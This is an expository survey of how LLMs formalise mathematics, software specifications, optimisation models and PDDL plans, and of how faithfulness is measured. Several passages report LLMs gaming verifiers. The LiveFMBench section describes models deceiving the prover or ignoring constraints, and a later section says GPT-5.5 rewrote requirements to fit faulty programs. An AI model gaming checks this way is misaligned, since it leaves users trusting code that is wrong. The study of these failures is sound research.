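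*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem with three formal versions, all of which Lean accepts as well formed. The theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set (for instance, an interval that includes its endpoints) attains its maximum. The literal version is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no values, and *The Faithfulness Gap* classes this version as unfaithful. Mathematicians take "nonempty" for granted, so the faithful version adds that condition. The third version swaps two phrases and says that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is true of any function, since the same point will do.

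Erdős problem 124 became the best-known case of this kind. In late November 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version of the problem within hours, and people shared the result as the solution to a problem that had been open for 30 years. In the Lean Zulip thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew Erdős's problems should first confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, answered that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

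The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

The answer depends heavily on whether 1 counts as a power. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a collection of conjectures in Lean, now lists the two versions separately. In the version that Aristotle solved, which Erdős published in 1997, the exponents start at 0. Since d⁰ = 1, the bases 3, 4 and 7 provide three separate 1s. In the version from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, the exponents start at some k ≥ 1, so none of the powers is 1.

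The formal statement therefore omitted the restriction to positive exponents. The 1996 version also requires the bases to have no common divisor greater than 1, a condition that matters only when 1 is excluded as a power. For example, the fractions for 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 add up to about 1.05, but every sum of positive powers of these numbers is a multiple of 3.

Leaving out the restriction makes the problem much easier. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that the omission made the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to an increasing list of whole numbers that starts with 1. If each number is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones, then every positive whole number is a sum of different numbers on the list.

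To apply the criterion, put all the powers of all the bases in one list and let x be any entry. For each base d, let dᵐ be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹ add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the smaller powers of all the bases add up to at least x − 1. So by the criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of the required kind, not only the large ones. Without the 1s, the total for each base falls by 1 and the argument no longer works.

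Checking the Lean statement against Erdős's 1997 text would not have caught this, because the restriction was missing from both. Erdős died in 1996, so he can't confirm what he meant. Bloom speculated that he had meant the harder version and miswritten it, but also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that it had been overlooked.

Other problems in the collection have similar faults. One contributor to Lean Zulip (2026) said some of the formal versions were wrong because Erdős's own statements were sloppy by formal standards. Another reported that AI-written submissions to the collection had become much better, though they often came from people who hadn't checked them. Any test that gives credit for settling a Lean statement, such as Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems, depends on someone having dealt with such faults first.

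A living author can clarify an ambiguous statement. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a pipeline that formalises a paper for the people who wrote it. It stops to ask them whenever a statement has more than one reading, and offers every repair as a proposal they can decline.

### Why definitions are harder

Even a short conjecture can be impossible for a translator to formalise, because its terms need formal definitions. When Aristotle's proof appeared, Buzzard gave the example of the famous Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which says that two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal. At the time, Mathlib defined the curves but neither quantity. Wu and colleagues had encountered a simpler form of the problem in 2022, when their LLM often failed to match phrases such as "the greatest possible value" with the corresponding definition in Isabelle.

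Writing a new definition is harder than writing a statement partly because a definition can't be false. Suppose an LLM defines a prime as a whole number that only 1 and the number itself divide, which makes 1 a prime. Lean accepts the definition, and many theorems remain true, such as that every prime greater than 2 is odd. The mistake may not show up until somebody tries to prove that every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, since 6 is now both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. The practical way to test a definition is to prove things that should follow from it, which requires someone to know what those things are.

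A definition can also be correct and still be a poor choice. In *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), an LLM-based system had to define the path of a moving point that obeys a certain equation. Its definition took the point's velocity and acceleration as separate inputs, with extra conditions connecting them to the path. Experts judged the definition faithful, but every later theorem had to repeat some of those conditions. The experts rewrote it using Mathlib's own notion of a derivative, which shortened the later theorems. Choosing a good definition requires considering everything that will use it.

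Errors in a definition also carry over to every statement that uses it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes the formalisation of a whole logic textbook. LLM agents did most of the work, but it still took experts about six months of working time. The experts raised more than 600 issues and themselves rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. *FormalTCS* (2026) is a benchmark of research-level theoretical computer science in which the task includes choosing a Lean representation for every notion. While building it, the researchers found that LLMs' translations of research statements needed expert correction more often than their complete proofs did.

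### Whole papers and books

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) notes that coding agents can now produce formal versions of entire textbooks within days. For research papers, the best measurements of faithfulness come from Bai and colleagues, who ran their system on 20 papers about mathematical optimisation. The system first splits a paper into definitions, lemmas and theorems and records how they depend on one another. For each item, one LLM agent drafts the Lean statement, a second compares it with the source, and a third repairs it until the second accepts it. Other agents then write the proofs.

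Lean accepted all 20 papers, with every proof complete. Four experts, two to each paper, then compared the statements with the sources and judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. The 21 errors were in seven papers, and a quarter of the items in the worst one were unfaithful. The system would probably score a little lower on mathematics in general. Bai and colleagues had built a library of background definitions and results for this field before they started, so part of the hardest work was already done.

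One of the 21 errors came from a remark that a path converges "by a similar argument" if a certain function has a certain property. The Lean version omits the path. It assumes that the function has the property and concludes the same thing, and its proof is a single word. Both the checking agent and Lean passed it. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), an account of formalising a probability textbook, warns of a similar failure, in which a helper lemma assumes what was to be proved. Under a scoring rule in *AIProver* (2026), a theorem whose statement doesn't match the source gets −1, however good its proof.

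Literal reading can also reveal gaps in proofs. The system in *Beyond the Library* formalised the main theorems of seven research papers. It checked each step against the paper's own definitions and found a gap in one published proof.

The largest project so far needed very little checking for faithfulness. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line Lean statement of the goal, and the agents wrote 29,511 intermediate theorems. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early.

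If the last line correctly states Fermat's claim and Lean accepts the proof, the result holds even if some of those theorems rest on badly chosen definitions. The last line is also easy to check, since it involves only positive whole numbers, addition and powers, and a program confirmed that it matched the version already in Mathlib. The agents' definitions were probably mostly sound anyway, because a wrong one would usually have blocked a later proof, and Buzzard considers such machine-written work robust enough to build on. For a proof of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, someone would also have to check the definitions of both quantities in the last line, and every definition those depend on.

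## Turning software requirements into formal specifications

Requests for software are rarely as clear as the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and whose meaning mathematicians agree on. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. An LLM will typically write a program that does the first, without asking which the user meant. A user who wanted the second may not notice, because the program runs and looks right.

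Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. This gap is as old as programming, but he thinks it is now the main obstacle to reliable software. LLMs write code faster than people can review it, and some users of coding agents no longer read the code at all. Verifiers, programs that try to prove other programs correct, have matured over decades, but they need a specification to check a program against, and most programs don't have one. Lahiri therefore wants researchers to focus on writing specifications instead of generating better code. Brooks also thought that deciding what to build was the hard part of software, but Lahiri expects LLMs to do much of the work of writing that decision down.

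He distinguishes this from autoformalisation in the narrow sense, which starts from a complete text. A request to a coding agent leaves things out. Settling the few points that an LLM is most likely to misread may be more useful than formalising everything.

### From single tests to whole languages

Lahiri arranges specifications by how much of a program's behaviour they cover. Tests cover the least. For example, a test might require that the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 become 1, 3, 4. This makes clear that the user wants every copy of a repeated number removed, rather than all but one, but it checks the program on only one list.

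A contract covers every input. It consists of a precondition, which states what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. For the second reading of the duplicates request, Lahiri's postcondition requires the output to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no other numbers. A program can check such a condition each time it runs. This postcondition is still incomplete, because it allows repeats in the output, such as 1, 1, 3, 4.

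In languages such as Dafny, or in Rust with the verifier Verus, programmers can write contracts that a verifier tries to prove for all possible inputs before the program runs. Such a proof is much stronger than a check on only the inputs that come up, but it usually needs hints as well as the contract. A common hint is a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time the program goes round a loop.

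Domain-specific languages, which are small languages for one kind of task, are at the far end. A specification in one of them is complete enough for a compiler to generate the program from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system in which LLM agents read the standards documents for network protocols and describe the message formats in a language called 3D. A compiler then produces a program that reads these messages and provably matches the description. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. The proof doesn't cover the agents' translation of the documents into 3D, which could still contain errors.

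### Testing a specification

Only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, but tests give a practical measure. Each test pairs an input with its correct output. A specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every pair. Its completeness is the fraction of pairs it rejects after the outputs have been altered to make them wrong. Both checks can be done before anyone has written the program.

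Lahiri applies the measure to a program that must return the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for it, which expert reviewers rated as strong. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear in the result twice. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, and the other rows below show ways of altering it.

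| Result | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification is sound on this test, but it rejects only two of the four wrong results. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it for any input. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" corrects the specification, so that an element is in the result exactly when it is in both lists. Across all the specifications in Lahiri's evaluation, the automatic measure also revealed three that the experts had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

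How well the measure works depends on the alterations. If order doesn't matter, changing 2, 3 to 3, 2 produces another correct result, so a perfect specification would accept it and score less than 100%. The most useful alterations resemble mistakes that people and LLMs make, because absurd ones are easy to reject and reveal little.

### How well LLMs write specifications

Lahiri reports that in a 2024 study he published with Madeline Endres and others, LLMs wrote postconditions for programs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that Daikon, an established tool, had missed. Daikon infers conditions from how a program behaves when it runs, so it can't distinguish intended behaviour from bugs. The postconditions are a useful extra check, but they missed most of the bugs, and the LLMs in the study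 are now old.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer LLMs on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. An LLM agent received each problem in ordinary language and had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. It could try its draft on three examples and revise it, within limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The researchers then ran the finished specification on hidden tests.

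One of their examples is a simple search, in which a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if the number isn't there. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the answer is 1. A specification can go wrong in four ways:

- The precondition demands that each number is larger than the one before, and so rejects this valid list.
- The precondition checks only the length of the list, and so accepts unsorted lists.
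- The postcondition doesn't allow −1, and so rejects the right answer when the number is missing.
- The postcondition requires only that the number is at the returned position, and so accepts 3.

The hidden tests check for all four kinds of mistake. Codeforces already had plenty of valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs came from "hacks", which are inputs that competitors write to break each other's programs after those programs have passed the official tests. If a hacked program gives a wrong answer, a faithful specification must reject that answer.

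| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

For nearly one problem in five, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted every correct case but also at least one incorrect one. Without the hacks, most of these mistakes would have gone unnoticed. The three lowest-ranked models often failed simply because their specifications didn't compile. Most of the tasks were feasible, since at least one of the six models succeeded on at least 86% of them.

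Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong specifications because it misunderstood the problems. They took 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly and that had only one correct output for each input. It solved 153 of these (82%) in Python. The LLM could therefore often solve a problem it had failed to specify, whereas in the sorting example someone could write the specification without knowing how to sort. This supports Lahiri's view of where the difficulty now lies, although LLMs have probably also seen far more Python than Verus.

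Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 22% of the problems. In one case, it described the correct answers with a complicated combination of intervals that excluded some of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler condition. Other specifications omitted a guarantee about the problem's inputs or accepted a rectangle that was not the best one. The agents were also inconsistent across repeated attempts at the same problem.

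### What acceptance by a verifier leaves out

Many evaluations count a specification as a success if a verifier shows that the program meets it, but the specification may require very little. In the extreme case, the postcondition is always true and any program passes.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often accepted contracts are inadequate. Four systems, running on five LLMs between them, wrote contracts and proofs for 762 functions that already had reference contracts. One function must return a shortest list from a collection of lists. A generated contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. If the collection contains the lists [1, 2] and [3], this contract allows [9]. Verus still accepted the contract because the program was correct, and a correct program also meets a weaker contract.

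Wang, Jiang and colleagues ran three checks on 7,081 accepted contracts. They looked for contracts that no input could satisfy or that any output would satisfy, tested the contracts on correct and incorrect cases, and asked Verus to prove each contract equivalent to the reference. All three checks passed for 42.3% of the contracts, and at least one check flagged 53.5%. For the rest, some checks were incomplete.

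Verus may fail to prove that two contracts are equivalent even when they are, so a flagged contract isn't always wrong. The tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted contracts, usually with a concrete counterexample, and Verus proved 46.8% equivalent to the reference. Between about a quarter and a little over half of the accepted contracts therefore probably differ from the reference. The LLMs, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were not the strongest available, so this range matters less than the size of the gap between how many contracts were accepted and how many were faithful.

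Acceptance by Verus was also a poor way to compare systems. The share of functions with accepted contracts was 20.6 percentage points higher for one system than for another using the same LLM, but the two differed by at most half a percentage point in how often their contracts were correct.

Tests also miss errors. Of the contracts that passed every test, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. To find out what tests miss, Wang, Jiang and colleagues changed some correct contracts. In one, they deleted the requirement that a number N be greater than 0. The contract still passed every test, because every invalid input in the tests also broke another rule, such as the one that N must equal the length of a list. A good set of tests needs invalid inputs that each break only one rule.

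The reference contracts used as the standard were sometimes wrong. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones, and reviewers found probable defects in 36. For a function that returns the smallest element of an array, the reference didn't require the result to be in the array. Eleven contracts generated by five LLMs included this requirement. When the researchers added it to the reference, Verus proved ten of the eleven equivalent to the corrected version.

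LLMs can also get a verifier's approval illegitimately, by deceiving the prover or ignoring constraints in the code. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-source LLMs C programs, each with a property to prove, and had them write the necessary specifications. The benchmark has 630 programs, 360 of them newly collected to reduce the chance that the LLMs had seen them in training. Excluding the illegitimate answers lowered the measured accuracy by about 20%. The most common error was a wrong loop invariant. The proof depends on these invariants, but a user who asks for a program usually has no opinion about them, so getting them wrong is different from misunderstanding a request.

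Training can reward a specification's completeness as well as its acceptance by a verifier. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained LLMs to write Dafny contracts for existing programs. A contract earned up to half the reward for compiling and passing the verifier. The other half depended on the fraction of altered outputs that the contract rejected, the same measure of completeness that Lahiri uses.

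One example of this effect is a function that reports whether an item with a given name is in a list. The reference contract required only that if the function reports a match, then one exists. It rejected just two of eight altered results, because a function that always reported "not found" would satisfy it. An earlier training method stopped rewarding improvement once a contract was provably stronger than the reference, and the LLM trained that way wrote a contract that rejected five. The LLM that Huang and colleagues trained made the same correction as in the common-elements example, requiring the function to report a match if and only if one exists, and its contract rejected all eight.

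Training brought modest gains. Huang and colleagues tested a small LLM, with 7 billion parameters, on 232 programs and allowed it eight attempts at each. The share of programs with at least one accepted contract rose from 11.2% to 16.8%, and the average share of altered outputs that the contracts rejected rose from 21% to 27%. GPT-5.1, which is much larger and had no special training for the task, reached 22.8% and 26.3%. When the researchers trained the small LLM without the reward for passing the verifier, its contracts rejected more wrong outputs, but the verifier accepted fewer contracts than before training.

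Huang and colleagues run the program and treat its outputs as correct, so the LLM learns to describe what a program does. If the program has a bug, a contract that scores perfectly will describe the buggy behaviour, which limits the method's use for Lahiri's purpose.

### When the program is wrong

In practice, people verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, recreated this situation with 1,403 human-written C programs, 500 correct and 903 incorrect, for 500 contest problems. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a contract for each program, and a verifier checked the program against it. A faithful contract should make verification fail for an incorrect program.

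For the correct programs, the verifier accepted 22.7% of the results when the LLMs saw only the program but, oddly, just 18.5% when they also saw the requirement. It accepted 9.3% when they saw the requirement and only the program's first line, which gives its inputs and type of output.

One example shows why including the requirement can lower the score. The task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that starts as one cell and grows by a layer at each step. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote a contract requiring the output to be 2n(n − 1) + 1, which the verifier proved immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count layer by layer, as the requirement did, and the verifier could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula. Proving the second contract would have been much better evidence that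 the program is correct, because the first only repeats the program's formula and would have passed even if that formula had been wrong.

For the incorrect programs, the LLMs received the requirement and the code, but no warning that the code was wrong. All three LLMs wrote a faithful contract that exposed the error in about a quarter of cases. GPT-5.5's 903 attempts divide as follows.

| Outcome | Contracts |
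|---|---|
| Faithful, and verification fails as it should | 235 |
| Unfaithful, but verification fails anyway | 156 |
| Verification passes because the contract copies the program's error | 27 |
| Verification passes because the contract is too weak | 6 |
| Could not be classified | 303 |
| Not well formed | 176 |

The verifier wrongly approved only 33 of the 903 programs, or 3.7%. But these are the most dangerous cases, because a user would take the approval as proof that the program is correct. In 27 of them, GPT-5.5 had in effect rewritten the requirement to fit the faulty program. For the strongest model in the study, rewriting requirements was a bigger problem than vagueness.

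The figure of a quarter is uncertain and may be too low. Many of GPT-5.5's unclassified contracts were complex, and some may have been faithful. The classification relied on up to 40 tests per contract and agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Wang, Chen and colleagues also switched off the LLMs' thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Xu and colleagues found that this mode improves specifications considerably. None of the studies described here tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which did so well on textbook mathematics.

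In a comparison on 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 did better without formal contracts. When it followed each program's steps in ordinary language and then judged whether the program met the requirement, it recognised 87.5% of the correct programs and wrongly approved 6.4% of the incorrect ones. When it used a formal contract and a verifier, it recognised only 25.2% of the correct programs. Some of its contracts were unfaithful or not well formed, and others were too hard to prove. Lahiri's claim that the bottleneck has moved to specification is therefore only partly right, because proving that a program meets its specification is also still difficult.

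### One model for the code and its specification

In that study, people had written the faulty code. When one LLM writes both the program and the specification, the two lack the independence that De Millo and colleagues asked for. A proof then can't reveal a misreading of the requirements that appears in both.

Verification can catch many more misreadings when the program and the specification are written independently. Suppose each request has two possible readings and an LLM picks the wrong one 10% of the time. If it writes both the program and the specification from the same reading, 10% of requests end with a wrong program that is proved to meet a wrong specification. If a second author writes the specification and also misreads 10% of requests, but independently, both misread the same request only 1% of the time. In another 18% of cases the two disagree, so verification should fail and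 somebody can ask the user which reading is right. But if the second author is an LLM that misreads the same requests as the first, both are still wrong 10% of the time.

Asking an LLM to check its own work is a weak safeguard. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications and approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried a different remedy, having the LLM work out the contract's main conditions from the requirement alone before it saw the code. Across the three LLMs, this raised the number of faithful contracts that exposed an error only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Adding rounds of revision, with feedback from the verifier and an LLM judge, raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision (251) than without it (256). When a faulty program fails verification, the LLM can change the contract or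 leave it alone, and changing it may bring it closer to the program's faulty behaviour.

Better evidence comes from sources that don't depend on the LLM's reading of the request. For example, people wrote the Codeforces hacks to break other people's programs, and the contest's own checker decided which answers were wrong. A company that replaces an old program can compare the new one's outputs with the old one's recorded outputs, as long as people trusted those. Users can also confirm a few examples, as in Lahiri's TiCoder system, which asks them to approve or reject individual tests. Such evidence doesn't have to be complete, since confirming just one example, that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4, rules out the wrong reading of the duplicates request.

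More tests don't help if they come from the same source as the specification. *VerusEval*, for example, used its reference contracts to label the test cases, and warns that agreement between the tests and the references is therefore not independent confirmation. Likewise, when an LLM writes the program, the contract and the tests, all three express the same interpretation of the requirements.

### From small functions to whole systems

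The C programs in the study by Wang, Chen and colleagues average 33 lines, and the requirements in contest problems are more detailed than those in most industrial documents. Even among these programs, when the LLMs were given only correct code, the verifier accepted 61% of the results for programs without branches or loops but only 5% for programs with nested loops. Much of this drop is probably due to harder proofs.

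If every part of a system needed a faithful specification, errors would add up quickly. If mistakes were independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate of 77.8% would produce ten correct specifications for a ten-function program only about 8% of the time (0.778^10).

However, this calculation is too pessimistic when a system is verified as a whole. When a verifier checks a function that calls another, it relies on the called function's contract, not its code. Suppose a function returns the largest number in a list, but its contract requires only that the result is no smaller than any number in the list. If a caller needs the result to be in the list, the caller's proof will fail, exposing the weak contract. Verification therefore tends to expose errors in the inner contracts, as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exposed wrong definitions. People could then focus on checking the outermost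 contract, which states what the whole system must do.

For ordinary software, that contract is much longer than Fermat's one line, because real systems change stored data, do several things at once and depend on other software. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a program that responds to events as they arrive, or for one that trains a machine-learning model. Most programming also consists of changing existing software. If a user asks an agent to "add caching", which means storing results for reuse, the specification has to describe both the change and everything that must stay the same. Lahiri lists both problems as unsolved.

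Automation has had some success beyond single functions. Besides the 20 network formats, Lahiri describes VeriStruct, a system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for standard data structures such as linked lists. In both cases, a standards document or textbook already set out what the software should do. The hospital at Yamanashi had no such document for its rotas, so a specification written before the first rota would have been incomplete even if an LLM had translated every word correctly.

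## Building models for optimisation and planning programs

Even a faithful software specification can be too hard for a verifier to prove. Optimisation and planning largely avoid this difficulty because the LLM only has to write a model of the problem. An established solver or planner then uses that model to find the answer, whose quality depends mainly on whether the model is right.

An optimisation model has three parts: variables for the quantities that someone must decide, an objective to maximise or minimise, and constraints that rule out unacceptable combinations. Writing the constraints can take more than translating the sentences of a problem description. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing which power units to run in each of five hours, where starting a unit costs money. Let u be 1 if a unit runs in a given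 hour and 0 if not, and let v be the same for the hour before. The model also needs a variable that the description doesn't mention, y, which adds the starting cost when it equals 1. The constraint y ≥ u − v forces y to be 1 when a unit goes from off to on.

### A right answer from a wrong model

Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y chairs a day, and earns 3 units of profit on a table and 2 on a chair. It can make at most 4 pieces, has wood for at most 2 tables, and can sell at most 3 chairs. The model maximises 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3. The best plan is 2 tables and 2 chairs, for a profit of 10.

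If an LLM omits the limit on chairs, the solver still returns 2 tables and 2 chairs, because that plan is below the limit. Anyone who checks only the profit will accept the model. If the workshop then expands to make 6 pieces a day, the correct model gives 2 tables and 3 chairs, for a profit of 12. The faulty one gives 2 tables and 4 chairs and predicts a profit of 14, but nobody will buy the fourth chair.

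Researchers in this field mostly score models by their optimal value, so it matters how often a wrong model gives the right value. In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) read all 359 models for which DeepSeek V4 Flash had obtained the right result and found errors in four. One model omitted a requirement to use at least 5 large boxes, which made no difference because the best plan used 6. Another set a supplier's minimum order at 100 chairs instead of 10, but the cheapest plan didn't use that supplier.

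Four in 359 is only about 1%, so the optimal value is a better test than the workshop example suggests. But each benchmark problem has only one set of numbers, and an error that makes no difference this month may matter next month, as with the ward's rota. An LLM can introduce a similar error when it turns a correct model into code. *OptArgus* (2026) points out that solver code can return the right value even if it omits a whole family of constraints.

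### What a solver's feedback reveals

The workshop also shows which errors a solver can detect.

| Version of the model | Solver's result |
|---|---|
| Correct | 10 |
| y ≤ 3 missing | 10 |
| y ≥ 3 instead of y ≤ 3 | 9 |
| x + y ≤ 4 missing | 12 |
| x + y ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3 both missing | Unbounded (profit can grow forever) |
| x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3 instead of x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3 | Infeasible (no plan meets every constraint) |
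| y used but never declared | Error message |

A solver can report code that doesn't run, constraints that contradict each other, or a missing limit that lets the objective grow forever, but it can't detect when a coherent model describes a different problem from the one in the request. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, cite earlier work in which the share of models that a solver could solve was up to ninety percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

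A warning can also lead an LLM to make a model worse. Some requests are contradictory, as most of the test cases at Yamanashi were, so a faithful model of them is infeasible. In one problem that Wu, Shen and colleagues reviewed, the text fixed a total at 500, but the LLM's model only required it to be at least 500. They counted this as an error even though the problem as stated had no solution.

Li and Hai get more information from the solver by changing the numbers in a problem and solving it again. Extra capacity should never make the best plan worse. If a company has no requirements to meet, its minimum cost should be zero. Swapping all the data between two interchangeable products should leave the optimal value unchanged. Failing such a test shows that a model is wrong, even when the correct answer is unknown.

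These tests raised no false alarms on Li and Hai's correct models. An earlier method, which flags a model if an extreme change to one number barely affects the result, flagged 54.9% of those models. When Li and Hai inserted errors into models, the tests caught 56.1% of errors of the main kinds and 40.4% of errors that left the optimal value unchanged.

The forgotten limit on chairs shows how an error can go undetected. When the workshop's capacity rises from 4 to 6, the faulty model's profit rises, as it should, but to 14 instead of 12. Only someone who knows the right figure will notice the error. Reducing the chair limit to zero leaves the faulty model's profit at 10, which is suspicious but doesn't prove an error, because a correct model would behave the same way if its best plan contained no chairs. Li and Hai prove that tests of this kind can't detect a constraint that makes no difference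 in any of the cases tried.

Their guarantee against false alarms also assumes that each number in the text has been correctly identified, for example as a cost or a capacity. In practice an LLM does this, and it makes mistakes. When Li and Hai examined flagged models that had the right optimal value, they traced only 23.2% of the flags to real defects. A later refinement removed most of the other flags.

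### Benchmarks and real projects

Research on this task with current methods began with the NL4Opt competition, whose test set contains 289 mostly simple word problems. OptiMUS, a 2024 system, divided the work between LLMs in fixed roles, with one formulating the model and another writing the code. Xiao and colleagues tested several methods on corrected benchmarks. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o got 61.2% of NL4Opt right and 38.1% of IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from industry. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists the best results from the literature, which are higher on NL4Opt (97.3%) and IndustryOR (57%) but reach only 31.1% on a set of retail problems with many interacting constraints.

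The benchmarks themselves contain many errors. Eleven experts working with Xiao and colleagues found faults in at least 26.4% of NL4Opt problems and 54% of IndustryOR problems. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) describes a separate effort to correct both sets. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that specialists, after a month of review, found errors in 50% of the original IndustryOR problems and 41% of those in OptMATH, another benchmark. The specialists also found five remaining faults in the corrected version of IndustryOR from *Solver-Informed RL*.

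Some of these faults are wrong answers, but others are in the questions, which may lack necessary data or not make clear whether a quantity must be a whole number. So even people who write benchmarks often fail to state a problem completely.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* treats the published scores as upper bounds because of these errors. That seems too pessimistic, since a wrong answer in the key will usually make a correct model count as a failure. The errors make the scores unreliable, but could make them too low as well as too high.

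Real projects avoid some of these problems, because a client has already accepted an expert's solution. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 31 tasks from paid projects in ten industrial settings, worth $3.68 million in total. Each LLM agent received the client's requirements and data, with identifying details removed, and could ask a simulated client for more facts. It then had to deliver a plan for every test case. A hidden program checked the plans against the client's requirements and compared their quality with the expert's. A delivery that broke any requirement scored 0, and one as good as the expert's scored 1.

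The best of 11 LLMs, Grok 4.6, met all the requirements in 88.39% of its attempts and had an average score of 0.87. Its plans that met the requirements were about 98% as good as the expert's, and some other LLMs slightly exceeded the experts on the tasks where they succeeded. About 86% of Grok's shortfall came from plans that broke a requirement. For these LLMs, meeting all the client's requirements is harder than finding a good plan once they have understood the task and written working code.

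GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 84.52% of its attempts at the projects, but got only 51.2% right in a single pass over the six benchmarks that Wu, Shen and colleagues used. The two figures measure different things, because in the projects it could run its code, revise it and ask questions, and it didn't have to match one exact value. The hidden program also checked only the plans, so a wrong model would have passed if it produced good plans in every test case.

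### Planning

The solution to a planning problem is a sequence of actions. The usual formal language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL model has two files. The domain file lists predicates, which are the kinds of statement that can be true or false, and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The problem file gives the initial state and the goal. Mensfelt and colleagues explain that PDDL only describes a problem, and a separate planner has to find the actions.

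Suppose three blocks A, B and C lie on a table, and someone asks a robot to build a tower with A on B and B on C. The predicates include "x is on y" and "x is clear", which means that nothing is on x. The action "stack x on y" has the preconditions that the robot is holding x and that y is clear. Its effects are that x is on y, y is no longer clear and the robot's hand is empty. If the LLM writes only "A is on B" as the goal, the planner will return a two-step plan that is correct for that goal, to pick up A and stack it on B, but that leaves B on the table instead of on C.

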